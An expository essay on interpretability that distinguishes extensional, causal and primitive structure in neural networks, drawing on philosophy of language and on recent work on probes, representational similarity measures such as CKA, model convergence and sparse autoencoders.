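# Extensional, causal and primitive structure in neural networks

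## What it means to say that a neural network has structure

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts them, example after example, until the network does some task well, such as sorting photographs or predicting the next word of a text. No programmer writes the steps that a trained network follows, so interpretability researchers try to work them out by examining the network's insides. They usually present their findings as claims about structure, reporting that they have found a network's features, the circuit behind some behaviour, or the algorithm that the network has learned.

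The claim that a neural network has structure can mean three things. It can mean that the network, or some part of it, responds similarly to certain inputs. This is *extensional structure*. It depends on which inputs a unit, a direction or a whole network responds to and how similar those responses are, and an observer can establish it without intervening on the network. The claim can also mean that changing an internal state changes later states and outputs in the way a proposed model predicts. This is *causal structure*. Finally, the claim can mean that a description identifies the basic operations from which the network builds its computation. An operation or variable that the description does not break down further is a *computational primitive*, and a description with the right primitives captures the network's *primitive structure*.

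### Layers, activations and directions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to work through by hand. It has thirteen units, each holding one number: four input units, two rows of four hidden units, and one output unit. Each row is a *layer*. Call the inputs x₁ to x₄. The first hidden unit computes x₁ − x₂ and replaces a negative result with zero. (This operation, max(0, n), is called ReLU. Without a step like this, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.) The second hidden unit does the same with x₂ − x₁, and the third and fourth treat x₃ and x₄ in the same way. The later layers also compute weighted sums and replace negative results with zero, but they use different weights. When every input is 0 or 1, the output distinguishes cases where the pairs (x₁, x₂) and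 (x₃, x₄) are both matched or both mismatched from cases where only one pair is matched.

A network's *activations* on a given input are the numbers its units take. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the activations of the first hidden layer are (1, 0, 0, 0).

Language models work on the same principle but are much larger. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes the usual design, the transformer. An embedding layer converts each word of the input into a list of numbers, and a stack of blocks then transforms these lists. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier words, and a multilayer perceptron, which consists of layers like those in the toy network. After the last block, the network assigns probabilities to possible next words, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" yields "Paris".

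In the first hidden layer of the toy network, no single unit shows whether x₁ equals x₂. The first unit is 0 when the inputs match, but also when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. The sum of the first two units, however, is 0 whenever the inputs match and 1 whenever they differ. The layer's four activations form a point in a four-dimensional space, and this sum measures how far the point lies along the *direction* (1, 1, 0, 0). So in this layer the property "x₁ and x₂ differ" corresponds to a direction. Something like this is normal in trained networks. Budding notes that the weights of individual nodes generally do not match rules one to one, because the network spreads what it represents over many nodes (distributed representation).

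Researchers use *feature* both for a property that a network represents (here, that two inputs differ) and for the unit or direction that represents it. They also disagree about what a property must do to qualify as a feature. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks generally encode properties as directions or as linear subspaces (the planes and higher-dimensional equivalents that several directions span). The toy network fits the hypothesis because someone chose its weights by hand, but whether trained networks fit it is an empirical question.

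A layer with a thousand units can represent more than a thousand properties if the network can tolerate some interference between them. This is called *superposition*. Suppose a layer has two units and must represent three properties. Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, but they can be 120 degrees apart. If one property is present at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. If two properties are present at once, each of them reads only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well when most properties are absent from most inputs, and a large network can use it to represent many more properties than it has units. As a result, a researcher who inspects units one by one may find that each responds to a mix of unrelated properties.

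### Ten names and ten predicates

The philosopher Gareth Evans devised an example in 1981 that distinguishes the three notions. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, gives the exact numbers. The example concerns speakers of a language with ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Every sentence combines one name with one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", then the sentence that combines them is true if and only if John is bald.

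A theory of meaning for this language is a set of axioms from which one can derive the condition under which each sentence is true. The theory T1 has 100 axioms, one for the truth condition of each sentence. The theory T2 has 21 axioms. Ten specify what each name refers to, ten specify what each predicate is true of, and one states that a sentence is true if and only if the object its name refers to satisfies its predicate. The two theories are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same 100 truth conditions, so we cannot tell which theory a speaker uses by asking what any sentence means.

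Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, doubted that there is any fact about which grammar a speaker follows. He imagined two English grammars, one in the old Latin style and one by the linguist Otto Jespersen, that count exactly the same strings of words as well-formed. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* the speech of all the boys, because both describe it truly. Each grammar *guides* only the boys who learned it, because guiding is causal, and Quine allowed it only where the speaker knows the rule and can state it. Native speakers of English are guided by neither grammar, although their speech fits both.

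Quine was arguing against Noam Chomsky's view that native speakers have one particular system of rules implicitly in mind, so that one of two equivalent grammars can be right and the other wrong. Suppose that one grammar divides a sentence *ABC* into *AB* and *C*, while an equivalent grammar divides it into *A* and *BC*. Quine argued that asking native speakers which division is the real one doesn't help, because the linguist does not yet understand the question either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* raises the same worry with the example of a cyclist, who can round a corner without knowing the equations of physics that correctly describe how she does it.

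Much the same worry applies to neural networks. In Budding's example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog. It conforms just as well to a rule about slitted and round pupils. The two rules are equivalent only on the pictures tested so far, and a cat with floppy ears would distinguish them. No sentence could distinguish T1 from T2, since they agree on every sentence.

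Quine did not say that the question was hopeless. He said that it needed evidence, and that the evidence had to come from some observable disposition of speakers beyond their verdicts on which strings are well-formed. (Whether Chomsky ever met the demand is still in dispute. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that he did, and argues against it.)

Evans's proposal supplies roughly the right kind of evidence. On his account, to know tacitly that *a* denotes John is to be disposed, on hearing *a* coupled with any predicate one understands, to judge the sentence true if and only if John satisfies that predicate. Evans meant dispositions in what he called a full-blooded sense, in which each one is an underlying state that causes the behaviour, and not a mere summary of behaviour, which would add nothing to T1. T1 therefore requires 100 such states, while T2 requires 20.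 Under T2, two states contribute to the response to any sentence, and each state contributes to the responses to ten.

The two speakers differ in how they learn and lose sentences. A speaker with the 20 states can understand a new sentence if its name and predicate have each appeared in other sentences, and ten well-chosen sentences contain every name and every predicate once. In a grid with names down the side and predicates along the top, losing the state for *a* through illness or forgetting removes a whole row of ten sentences. Losing the states for both *a* and *F* removes a row and a column, or nineteen sentences. For a speaker with 100 separate states, learning one sentence does not help with another, and there is no reason for losses to fall in rows.

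Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the speaker's brain would settle the matter. Wright thinks the patterns of learning and loss come first, because they are what would lead anyone to prefer one account of the brain over another. The two kinds of evidence are much less separate for artificial networks. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can record and change any state of such a network, limited only by the computation their tools require. Researchers can therefore remove the state for *a* themselves instead of waiting for an illness to do it.

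### What joint loss leaves open

Evidence of this sort favours T2 over T1 as an account of what causes what. For several reasons, it does not show that the axioms of T2 are primitives, meaning the basic operations from which the speaker's understanding is built.

T2 has 21 axioms, but Evans gives the speaker only 20 states, so no state corresponds to the rule of combination. Wright objects that T2 cannot derive a single truth condition without that rule, yet anyone who has the dispositions for names and predicates, as Evans defines them, already combines names and predicates correctly. If the axioms only described the dispositions, the rule would be redundant. Wright could think of no plausible change to Evans's account that would give the rule a role.

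A rival theory fits 20 states at least as well. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) sets out a theory T3, which drops the separate rule and builds it into each predicate axiom, so that the axiom for *F* gives the condition under which a sentence combining *F* with any name is true. That leaves ten axioms for names and ten for predicates. T2 and T3 predict the same patterns in which sentences a speaker will learn or lose together, but they have different primitives, because combination is a distinct operation only in T2. The philosopher Martin Davies, who built his own account of tacit knowledge on Evans's, proposed to distinguish the two by looking at how speakers revise what they know. A change in how names and predicates combine would presumably take one revision for a speaker who tacitly knows T2 and ten for a speaker who tacitly knows T3.

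Davies also invented a case in which joint loss points to the wrong theory. A speaker follows T1 and stores its 100 results in a ten-by-ten block of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, and when a supply line fails, the speaker loses just those sentences that share a name or share a predicate. From outside this looks exactly like T2, though the speaker has no axiom about any name. Davies argued that the supply lines are not sensitive to the information in the cells, and for that reason he took evidence from revision to be a stricter test. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that revision rules out such cases, since it only ties the causes more closely to the information, and someone may yet devise a similar case for revision. The doubt seems fair, because it is hard to name a pattern of changes that could come about in only one way.

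Wright's most general objection applies even to ordinary speakers, and even if all the evidence about learning and loss comes in as Evans hoped. A defender of T1 can keep the list of 100 truth conditions and add a causal claim to it, for instance that the same brain state helps to produce the response to every sentence containing *a*. The enlarged T1 predicts everything that T2 predicts. Wright therefore asked why anyone should prefer axioms about what names refer to if the aim was only to record the causes. He tentatively suggested treating a theory of meaning as something like a computer program that speakers embody, much as homing pigeons might embody a program for finding their way. On that view, the states that carry the program need not match its axioms one to one. He admitted that nobody had yet made clear what it is for a system to embody a piece of information.

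### Two uses of "extensional"

"Extensional", "causal" and "primitive" structure are convenient labels for distinctions that authors name differently and sometimes draw in different places. Quine's "guiding" is causal, but it also requires that the speaker can state the rule, which no one requires of the units in a network. Budding, following Davies, uses a three-level scale, from conformity to a rule through tacit knowledge of it to explicit knowledge. Geiger and colleagues write about causal models and the operations one allows on them.

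The word "extensional" has two uses. In Quine's use, it concerns results taken as a whole, so a network's extension is the complete list of its inputs with their outputs, regardless of what happens in between. The word can also describe which inputs a given unit or direction inside the network responds to, and which inputs produce similar activations. These are still responses, but internal ones, and two networks with identical input-output lists can differ in them completely.

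The thirteen-unit network's input-output list has sixteen lines, and the answer is "yes" exactly when the number of ones among the inputs is even. A device that compared x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ would produce the same sixteen lines, so the list is not enough to establish that this network compares x₁ with x₂, just as the list of well-formed sentences was not enough to choose between *AB* + *C* and *A* + *BC*. Examining the hidden units settles part of the question. Every unit of the first hidden layer is zero on both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). But x₁ equals x₃ only in the first of these inputs, so that layer cannot contain the comparison of x₁ with x₃, and no later layer can recover it.

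The first hidden layer contains the comparison of pairs, but we have to intervene on the network to find out whether the later layers use it. Suppose we run the network on (0, 0, 0, 0), where the answer is "yes", and overwrite the third and fourth hidden units with 1 and 0, the values they take on (0, 0, 1, 0). Researchers call this an interchange intervention. If the later layers use the comparison, the network should now output "no", as though x₃ and x₄ were mismatched, and it does.

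Causal evidence is the same kind of evidence as extensional evidence, because the result of every intervention can be added to the same list. For Evans's language, the list would give the speaker's response to each of the 100 sentences, first with all 20 states intact and then with each state removed in turn, which makes 2,100 entries. The original T1 and T2 agree on the 100 entries for the intact speaker but differ on the others. T2 and T3 agree on all 2,100, so an observer can distinguish them only by allowing a further operation, such as revising a rule. Whether two descriptions are equivalent therefore depends on which operations are allowed, and so does the line between extensional and causal structure.

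Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the choice determines what counts as a cause. The toy network's circuit has one variable for whether x₁ matches x₂, another for whether x₃ matches x₄, and an output that compares the two. A second model keeps the first variable, but its other internal variable computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies that answer. Every state of one model translates into exactly one state of the other. Yet flipping the x₁–x₂ variable flips the output in the circuit and changes nothing further in the second model. The two can still describe a single system, because a change to one variable in the circuit corresponds to a coordinated change of two variables in the second model. We still have to decide which of these changes is the simple one. In an actual network, overwriting the activation of one unit is the obvious candidate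 for a basic operation. Superposition is a reason to doubt it, since a property that lies along a direction may involve hundreds of units, and changing any one of them disturbs many other properties.

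## Measuring structure by similarity and decodability

Researchers can learn a lot about a trained network without overwriting anything in it. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations of one layer, and look for patterns in them. A layer's activations on an input are its *representation* of that input. Any patterns they find are extensional structure in the network's internal responses.

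Two networks might each encode four objects: a red egg, a red cube, a blue egg and a blue cube. The first uses a two-variable code, with one unit that is 1 for blue objects and 0 for red ones, and another that is 1 for cubes and 0 for eggs. The second has four units, one for each object. Later layers could name the object correctly from either code. The table also shows the two-variable code rotated by 45 degrees, which replaces each unit with a mixture of the two.

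| Object | Two-variable code | One unit per object | Rotated two-variable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red egg | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Red cube | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Blue egg | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Blue cube | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.41, 0 |

### Reading a unit by its strongest inputs

The simplest method examines one unit at a time. A researcher runs the network on a large collection of inputs, sorts them by how strongly the unit responds, and writes down what the top twenty or so have in common. This works for the colour unit of the two-variable code, which responds most strongly to the two blue objects. The rotation preserves all the information in the layer, but the first unit now adds blueness to cubeness, so it responds most to the blue cube and half as strongly to the red cube and the blue egg. Someone who looked only at the top of the list would mistake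 it for a blue-cube detector.

A strong response can also hide a weaker one. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on strings of 32 binary inputs to give two answers at once. The easy answer was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether four other inputs contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned to give both answers perfectly, even on strings that were not in the training data. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer's activations each property could explain. At that layer, the only remaining step was to read off the two yes-or-no answers.

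Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation biases* that the easy property explained over 50 percent of the variance in the network's activity, while the hard one explained around 5 percent. Most individual units followed the easy property, and it tended to explain more of the activity even in units that carried information about the hard one. A researcher who sorted inputs by the activation of such a unit would probably label it with the easy property and overlook the hard one.

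### Probes and what they can decode

To look for a property across many units at once, researchers train a *probe*, a small model that predicts the property from a layer's activations. They record the activations on a set of inputs and label each input with the property to create the training data. If the probe also predicts the labels of inputs it was not trained on, the property is *decodable* from that layer. Most probes are linear, which means they compute a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a threshold.

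A linear probe can decode colour from the code with one unit per object by adding the blue-egg and blue-cube units. But there are sixteen ways to give each of the four objects a "yes" or a "no", and a weighted sum of the four units can reproduce any of them just as well. (With the two-variable code, a linear probe can reproduce only fourteen. It fails on the two that give the red egg and the blue cube one label and the other two objects the opposite one.) Perfect accuracy on colour is therefore not evidence that this network represents colour in particular.

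A *control task* checks for this problem. The researcher gives each object a random label, keeps that label fixed whenever the object recurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task. For colour in the code with one unit per object, both accuracies are 100 percent, so selectivity is zero. Large, flexible probes tend to have low selectivity, because they can memorise labels that have nothing to do with how the network organises its inputs.

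*Description-length probing* measures how easily a probe learns a property as well as how accurately it predicts it. Imagine sending 1,000 yes-or-no labels to someone who already has the activations. Without a probe, this takes 1,000 bits. To shorten the message, sender and receiver can both train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the rest. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* then takes −log₂ *p* bits, so one predicted with probability 0.99 takes about 0.0145 bits. If the probe for one property is useless for the first 100 labels and that good from then on, the whole message takes about 113 bits. If the probe for another property needs 500 labels to become that good, the message takes about 507 bits. Both probes reach the same accuracy, but the first property is more accessible in the layer's activations.

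Control tasks and description lengths measure how easily an outsider can extract a property, not whether the network does so. For example, in the first hidden layer of the thirteen-unit network described earlier, the first unit is 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the second is 1 only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. A probe can therefore decode which of the two inputs is larger, with perfect accuracy and a very short description. But the network's answer depends only on whether the number of ones is even, so exchanging the activations of these two units never changes the output.

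In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role, and they conclude that probes are fundamentally unable to measure causal properties directly. Such cases also occur in networks that were not built to demonstrate them. In the experiment with the 32 binary inputs, Lampinen and colleagues found that a linear probe could decode the easy property from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy, because the property had survived a few layers of random weights.

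Conversely, a system can depend on information that an ordinary probe would miss. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which allows arbitrary calculations on encrypted numbers. Each step takes in and produces encrypted numbers, which anyone with the key can decrypt to get the correct intermediate result. All the variables are present, but the encryption is designed to make them hard to decode. The method is too slow for many practical uses, which is some reason to expect trained networks to learn simpler codes. Still, the example shows that we can't conclude a system doesn't compute a variable just because we failed to decode it.

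### Comparing whole representations

Unlike probing, *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, does not require the researcher to guess which property to look for. Within each network, the researcher measures the distance between the representations of each pair of inputs, then correlates the two networks' lists of distances. This avoids having to match the units of one network with those of the other, which may have a different number of units.

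The four objects make six pairs. In the two-variable code, objects that differ in one respect are at distance 1 and objects that differ in both are at distance √2, or about 1.41. With one unit per object, every pair is at distance √2. The codes thus divide the objects differently, because only the two-variable code puts a red egg closer to a red cube than to a blue cube. (The correlation is undefined here, since one of the lists doesn't vary.)

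Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed another way to compare the two sets of similarities, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which has become one of the most widely used measures. Let X be a table with one row for each input and one column for each unit of a network. Let Y be the same kind of table for another network, with the same inputs in the same order. Subtract from each column its mean. Then the linear version of CKA is

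CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX shows how much one unit of the first network varies together with one unit of the second, and the numerator adds up the squares of all these. Kornblith and colleagues show that the same number comes from multiplying the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs, entry by entry, and adding up the products. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) therefore describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two similarity tables. It ranges from 0 to 1.

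For the four objects, centring the two-variable code turns each 0 into −½ and each 1 into ½. Its two columns are then uncorrelated and each has length 1, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √2. Centring the code with one unit per object gives a table with ¾ on the diagonal and −¼ everywhere else, so ‖YᵀY‖ = √3. YᵀX equals X, which has eight entries of ±½, so the numerator ‖YᵀX‖² is 8 × ¼ = 2. CKA is therefore 2/(√2 · √3) = 2/√6, or about 0.82.

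That looks like a high score for two codes that group the objects so differently, and it isn't specific to colour and shape. Suppose we keep the colour unit but replace the shape unit with one that is 1 for the red egg and the blue cube and 0 for the other two objects. This new code also scores 0.82 against the code with one unit per object, but only 0.5 against the original two-variable code.

Adding a constant to a unit does not change CKA, because CKA centres the activations. Multiplying all units by the same positive number does not change it either, and neither does rotating or reflecting the activation space, which includes reordering the units. The rotated code in the table therefore has a CKA of exactly 1 with the original, although neither of its units does what it did before. CKA can't show what individual neurons do.

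However, CKA is sensitive to stretching some directions more than others. Suppose the colour unit takes the values 0 and 3 instead of 0 and 1. Dividing the corresponding weights in the next layer by three keeps the network's behaviour exactly the same. But the CKA between the original code and the stretched one is 10/√164, or about 0.78. By this measure, the two-variable code is less similar to a stretched copy of itself than to a code with one unit per object.

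Kornblith and colleagues accepted this for two reasons. First, they proved that any measure which ignores all invertible linear changes, including stretching, gives the same score to every representation with at least as many independent units as there are inputs. Some layers have more units than there are training examples, so such a measure is useless for them. Second, they argued that scale matters in training, because gradient descent (the usual procedure for adjusting weights) learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most.

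One test of the measures used ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design, trained from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 percent of the time, and linear regression did so 45.4 percent of the time. Several versions of canonical correlation analysis, an older method that wholly or partly ignores stretching, scored between 1.4 and 15.1 percent. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well. These results are good evidence that CKA detects something real about these networks, but they only show that it can match layers between networks with the same design and task, which is a fairly easy test.

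A CKA score also depends on which inputs the researcher uses and how many. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA gave stable scores for image models when computed on 10,000 images, but a version that gives most weight to small distances needed 30,000.

### Where similarity and function come apart

The stretched code is one example of a general way to change a hidden representation without changing the network's output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers of weights and no ReLU, which compute W₂W₁x from an input x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation to QW₁x but leaves the output the same for every input, because the two changes cancel. A rotation preserves the similarities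 among inputs, but a Q that stretches some directions more than others generally changes them.

Braun and colleagues used a task in which a network must place items in a tree of categories. They found weights that solve it perfectly even though the hidden representations of the items form the shape of an elephant. Two networks can also share a hidden representation and compute different functions, since we can change W₂ without changing W₁.

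Most such solutions use larger weights than the task requires. Braun and colleagues looked at the solutions with the smallest total weight size. These still differ by rotations, but they all have the same similarities among inputs, which the training data determine. Networks that tolerate noise in their weights must also use representations that reflect the task, but networks that tolerate noise in their inputs or generalise well need not. The proofs cover only linear networks, though simulations with nonlinear ones followed the same pattern. So when two trained networks have similar representations, their shared function is not enough to explain the similarity, and some further pressure, such as one towards small weights or robustness to weight noise, must also be involved.

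Actual training can produce misleading similarities. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare many networks, each trained to compute two properties of its input. Two networks that computed the same kind of hard property, parity (odd or even), could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy properties. A different distance measure gave much the same result. They also describe a related comparison, in which a network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task.

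The gap between easy and hard properties seems to have two causes. First, networks usually learn easy properties earlier, and properties they learn early take up more of the variation in activations. Second, networks can compute a hard property in more ways. For "exactly one of A and B", a network can compute "A or B" and "A and B" and combine them, or it can compute "A without B" and "B without A". These intermediate steps produce different patterns of similarity. When the researchers trained networks on the hard property first, and also counted every pattern in the inputs relevant to it, the gap vanished.

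The weaker signal was just as necessary. Shifting the activations along the hard property's direction flipped the answer for that property without changing the answer for the easy one, and the shift required was smaller than for the easy property. Yet reducing the layer to the two directions with the most variation would have removed the hard property completely, and accuracy on it stayed at chance until at least four directions were kept. The bias is not universal, since in some image networks shape accounted for more of the variation than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and in one setting a different optimiser slightly reversed the usual pattern. But RSA and CKA both give more weight to whatever varies most, and so do methods that reconstruct activations, such as sparse autoencoders.

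*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every input. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture it draws is the complete list of its inputs and outputs. One network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation from fifteen pictures at a time. The researchers trained the other, which has the same architecture, to reproduce that skull by gradient descent, and the two pictures look identical.

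Since every hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, the researchers could draw each unit's whole response as a picture instead of selecting its strongest inputs. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures look like a patchwork, and their left and right halves match only in the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call such a representation *fractured* (the network does the same job several times over in disconnected pieces) and *entangled* (pieces that should be independent affect one another). Changing a single weight in the bred network might open the mouth or close one eye, while in the trained network it only distorted the skull.

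The rotated eggs and cubes suggest an objection. Perhaps the trained network has the same tidy features, and they only look untidy because they don't line up with its units. Kumar and colleagues reply that the trained network contains fine-grained patterns that look nothing like a skull, and that it still distorts the picture when they change its weights along random directions instead of one at a time. The reply seems right to me as far as the skull goes, because

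 a rotation can only add and subtract patterns that a layer already contains, and sums of smooth, skull-like shapes would hardly produce such clutter. But the detailed comparisons cover three pictures, and the networks are tiny. For language models the evidence in the paper is behavioural and weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three trials out of three, and got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. That fits the idea of separate counting mechanisms, but it would also fit one mechanism that sometimes receives bad inputs.

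### Whether different models converge

If networks can do the same thing with such different internals, any similarity among them needs explaining. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent things more similarly as they become more capable. They argued that this happens even between image models and text models, and that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

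*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of the evidence for this hypothesis comes from the way researchers measure similarity. When the number of inputs is limited, even unrelated representations have a CKA above zero, because some units of one network vary together with some units of the other by chance. This baseline grows roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of inputs, so larger models look more alike because their layers are wider. Depth also raises the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers have 144 pairs of layers and two with 48 layers have 2,304, so the best match improves by chance alone.

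Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep one network's representations in order, randomly reassign the other network's representations to inputs, and recompute the score, repeating this many times. They count the original score only to the extent that it exceeds what shuffling usually produces. If the original score was the best match over all layers, they also take the best match over all layers in each shuffle.

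We can apply this to the eggs and cubes. The code with one unit per object keeps all four objects equally far apart, so it makes no difference which object goes with which unit. Every shuffle gives 0.82 again, and the corrected score is zero. (Four objects are too few for the test to establish anything, since even two identical two-variable codes would match perfectly in a third of all shuffles.)

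After the correction, the trend towards convergence in CKA and similar global measures largely disappeared. A local measure lists each input's *k* nearest neighbours in each network and takes the fraction that the lists share. For *n* inputs, the fraction expected by chance is only *k*/(*n* − 1), or 1 percent for ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs, regardless of the network's width. The lists from image and text models still overlapped significantly, but the distances between neighbours did not match significantly. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

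Global convergence may still exist. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself make the trend disappear, and they regard the question as open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in more than scale. Neighbour lists record only which inputs are close, while CKA also depends on the sizes of the similarities, so a difference between their results may not reflect a difference between local and global structure.

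*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis has no definite truth value until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences they ignore. If they ignore every invertible linear change, almost any two wide networks agree on a small sample, as Kornblith and colleagues had proved. If they require all distances to match, models with different widths and training objectives will generally fail to match. Philosophers make a related complaint about similarity in general, that any two things are alike in some respect. The neighbour result still has content because it specifies what it compares, but the claim that "the models are converging" can't yet be tested because it doesn't.

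Even if some convergence is real, it might reveal little about how the models compute. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found a CKA of 0.864 among untrained models and 0.612 among trained ones, so training had made them less alike. Kornblith and colleagues had made a different comparison, finding that trained image networks resembled one another much more than they resembled untrained ones. The similarity that remained among the trained language models was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the models form an answer, and it was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper attributes this similarity to shared architecture and training data statistics.

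Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may mainly be converging on the easiest properties, which dominate their representations whether or not they matter most to the computation. They also allow for a more optimistic explanation, that only some representations are efficient to compute or easy to learn, so different networks converge on them for good reasons. The result about small weights from Braun and colleagues gives this some support, at least for linear networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, but neither explanation depends on that inference. Deciding between them would require removing the easy properties from the comparison and checking whether the networks still represent the hard ones similarly. That is difficult in a large language model because nobody has a list of the hard properties.

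## Whether sparse autoencoders find a network's own features

Researchers train *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) on a network's activations to list the properties the network represents without naming them in advance. An SAE is a small, separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the inputs on which it is active. Many have hoped that the dictionary would contain the features the network itself uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

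### How sparsity is supposed to select a decomposition

Given a layer's activations x, an SAE's encoder computes a longer list of numbers f, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the activations:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The SAE learns the weights W and b, and σ sets negative numbers to zero. Each position in f is a *latent*. A latent has an activation on every input and a fixed direction, which is its column of W_dec. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

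‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. In the original design, S(f) is the sum of the activations, and every direction has a fixed length of 1 (otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty just by lengthening its directions). TopK SAEs have no penalty. They keep the k largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero.

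An SAE usually has many more latents than the layer has units, so there are infinitely many ways to write the same activations as a sum of its directions. Sparsity narrows the choice, as the eggs and cubes show. In the rotated code, each unit mixes colour and shape. A dictionary whose directions follow the units can rebuild all four objects with a total of five active latents: two each for the red cube and the blue egg, and one for the blue cube. A dictionary with one direction for "blue" and one for "cube" needs only four, so the sparser dictionary recovers the two properties that the rotation mixed.

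Adding a third latent for "blue cube" lowers the total to three, and the reconstruction is still perfect. But the "cube" latent no longer fires on the blue cube.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

In real SAEs, too, several narrower latents often replace a broad one as researchers add latents. They call this *feature splitting*. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens (words or pieces of words) that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a lowercase l. This split is fairly harmless, since the two latents together still cover the tokens that start with that letter.

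*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues examined an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B in which one latent appears to mean "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction contains a small component along the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers asked the model for the word's first letter and switched latents off one at a time, the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. The effect vanished when they removed the S component from its direction. So the model still had the information, but anyone who relied on the "starts with S" latent would have missed it.

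To find the cause of absorption, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four perpendicular features, each of strength 1. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then let feature 1 occur only together with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 came to represent the sum of both directions. When the latents' directions have length 1, this lowers the sparsity penalty for the pair from 2 to √2 (about 1.41). Language has many features that occur only alongside a more general one, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider SAEs (those with more latents) and in sparser ones.

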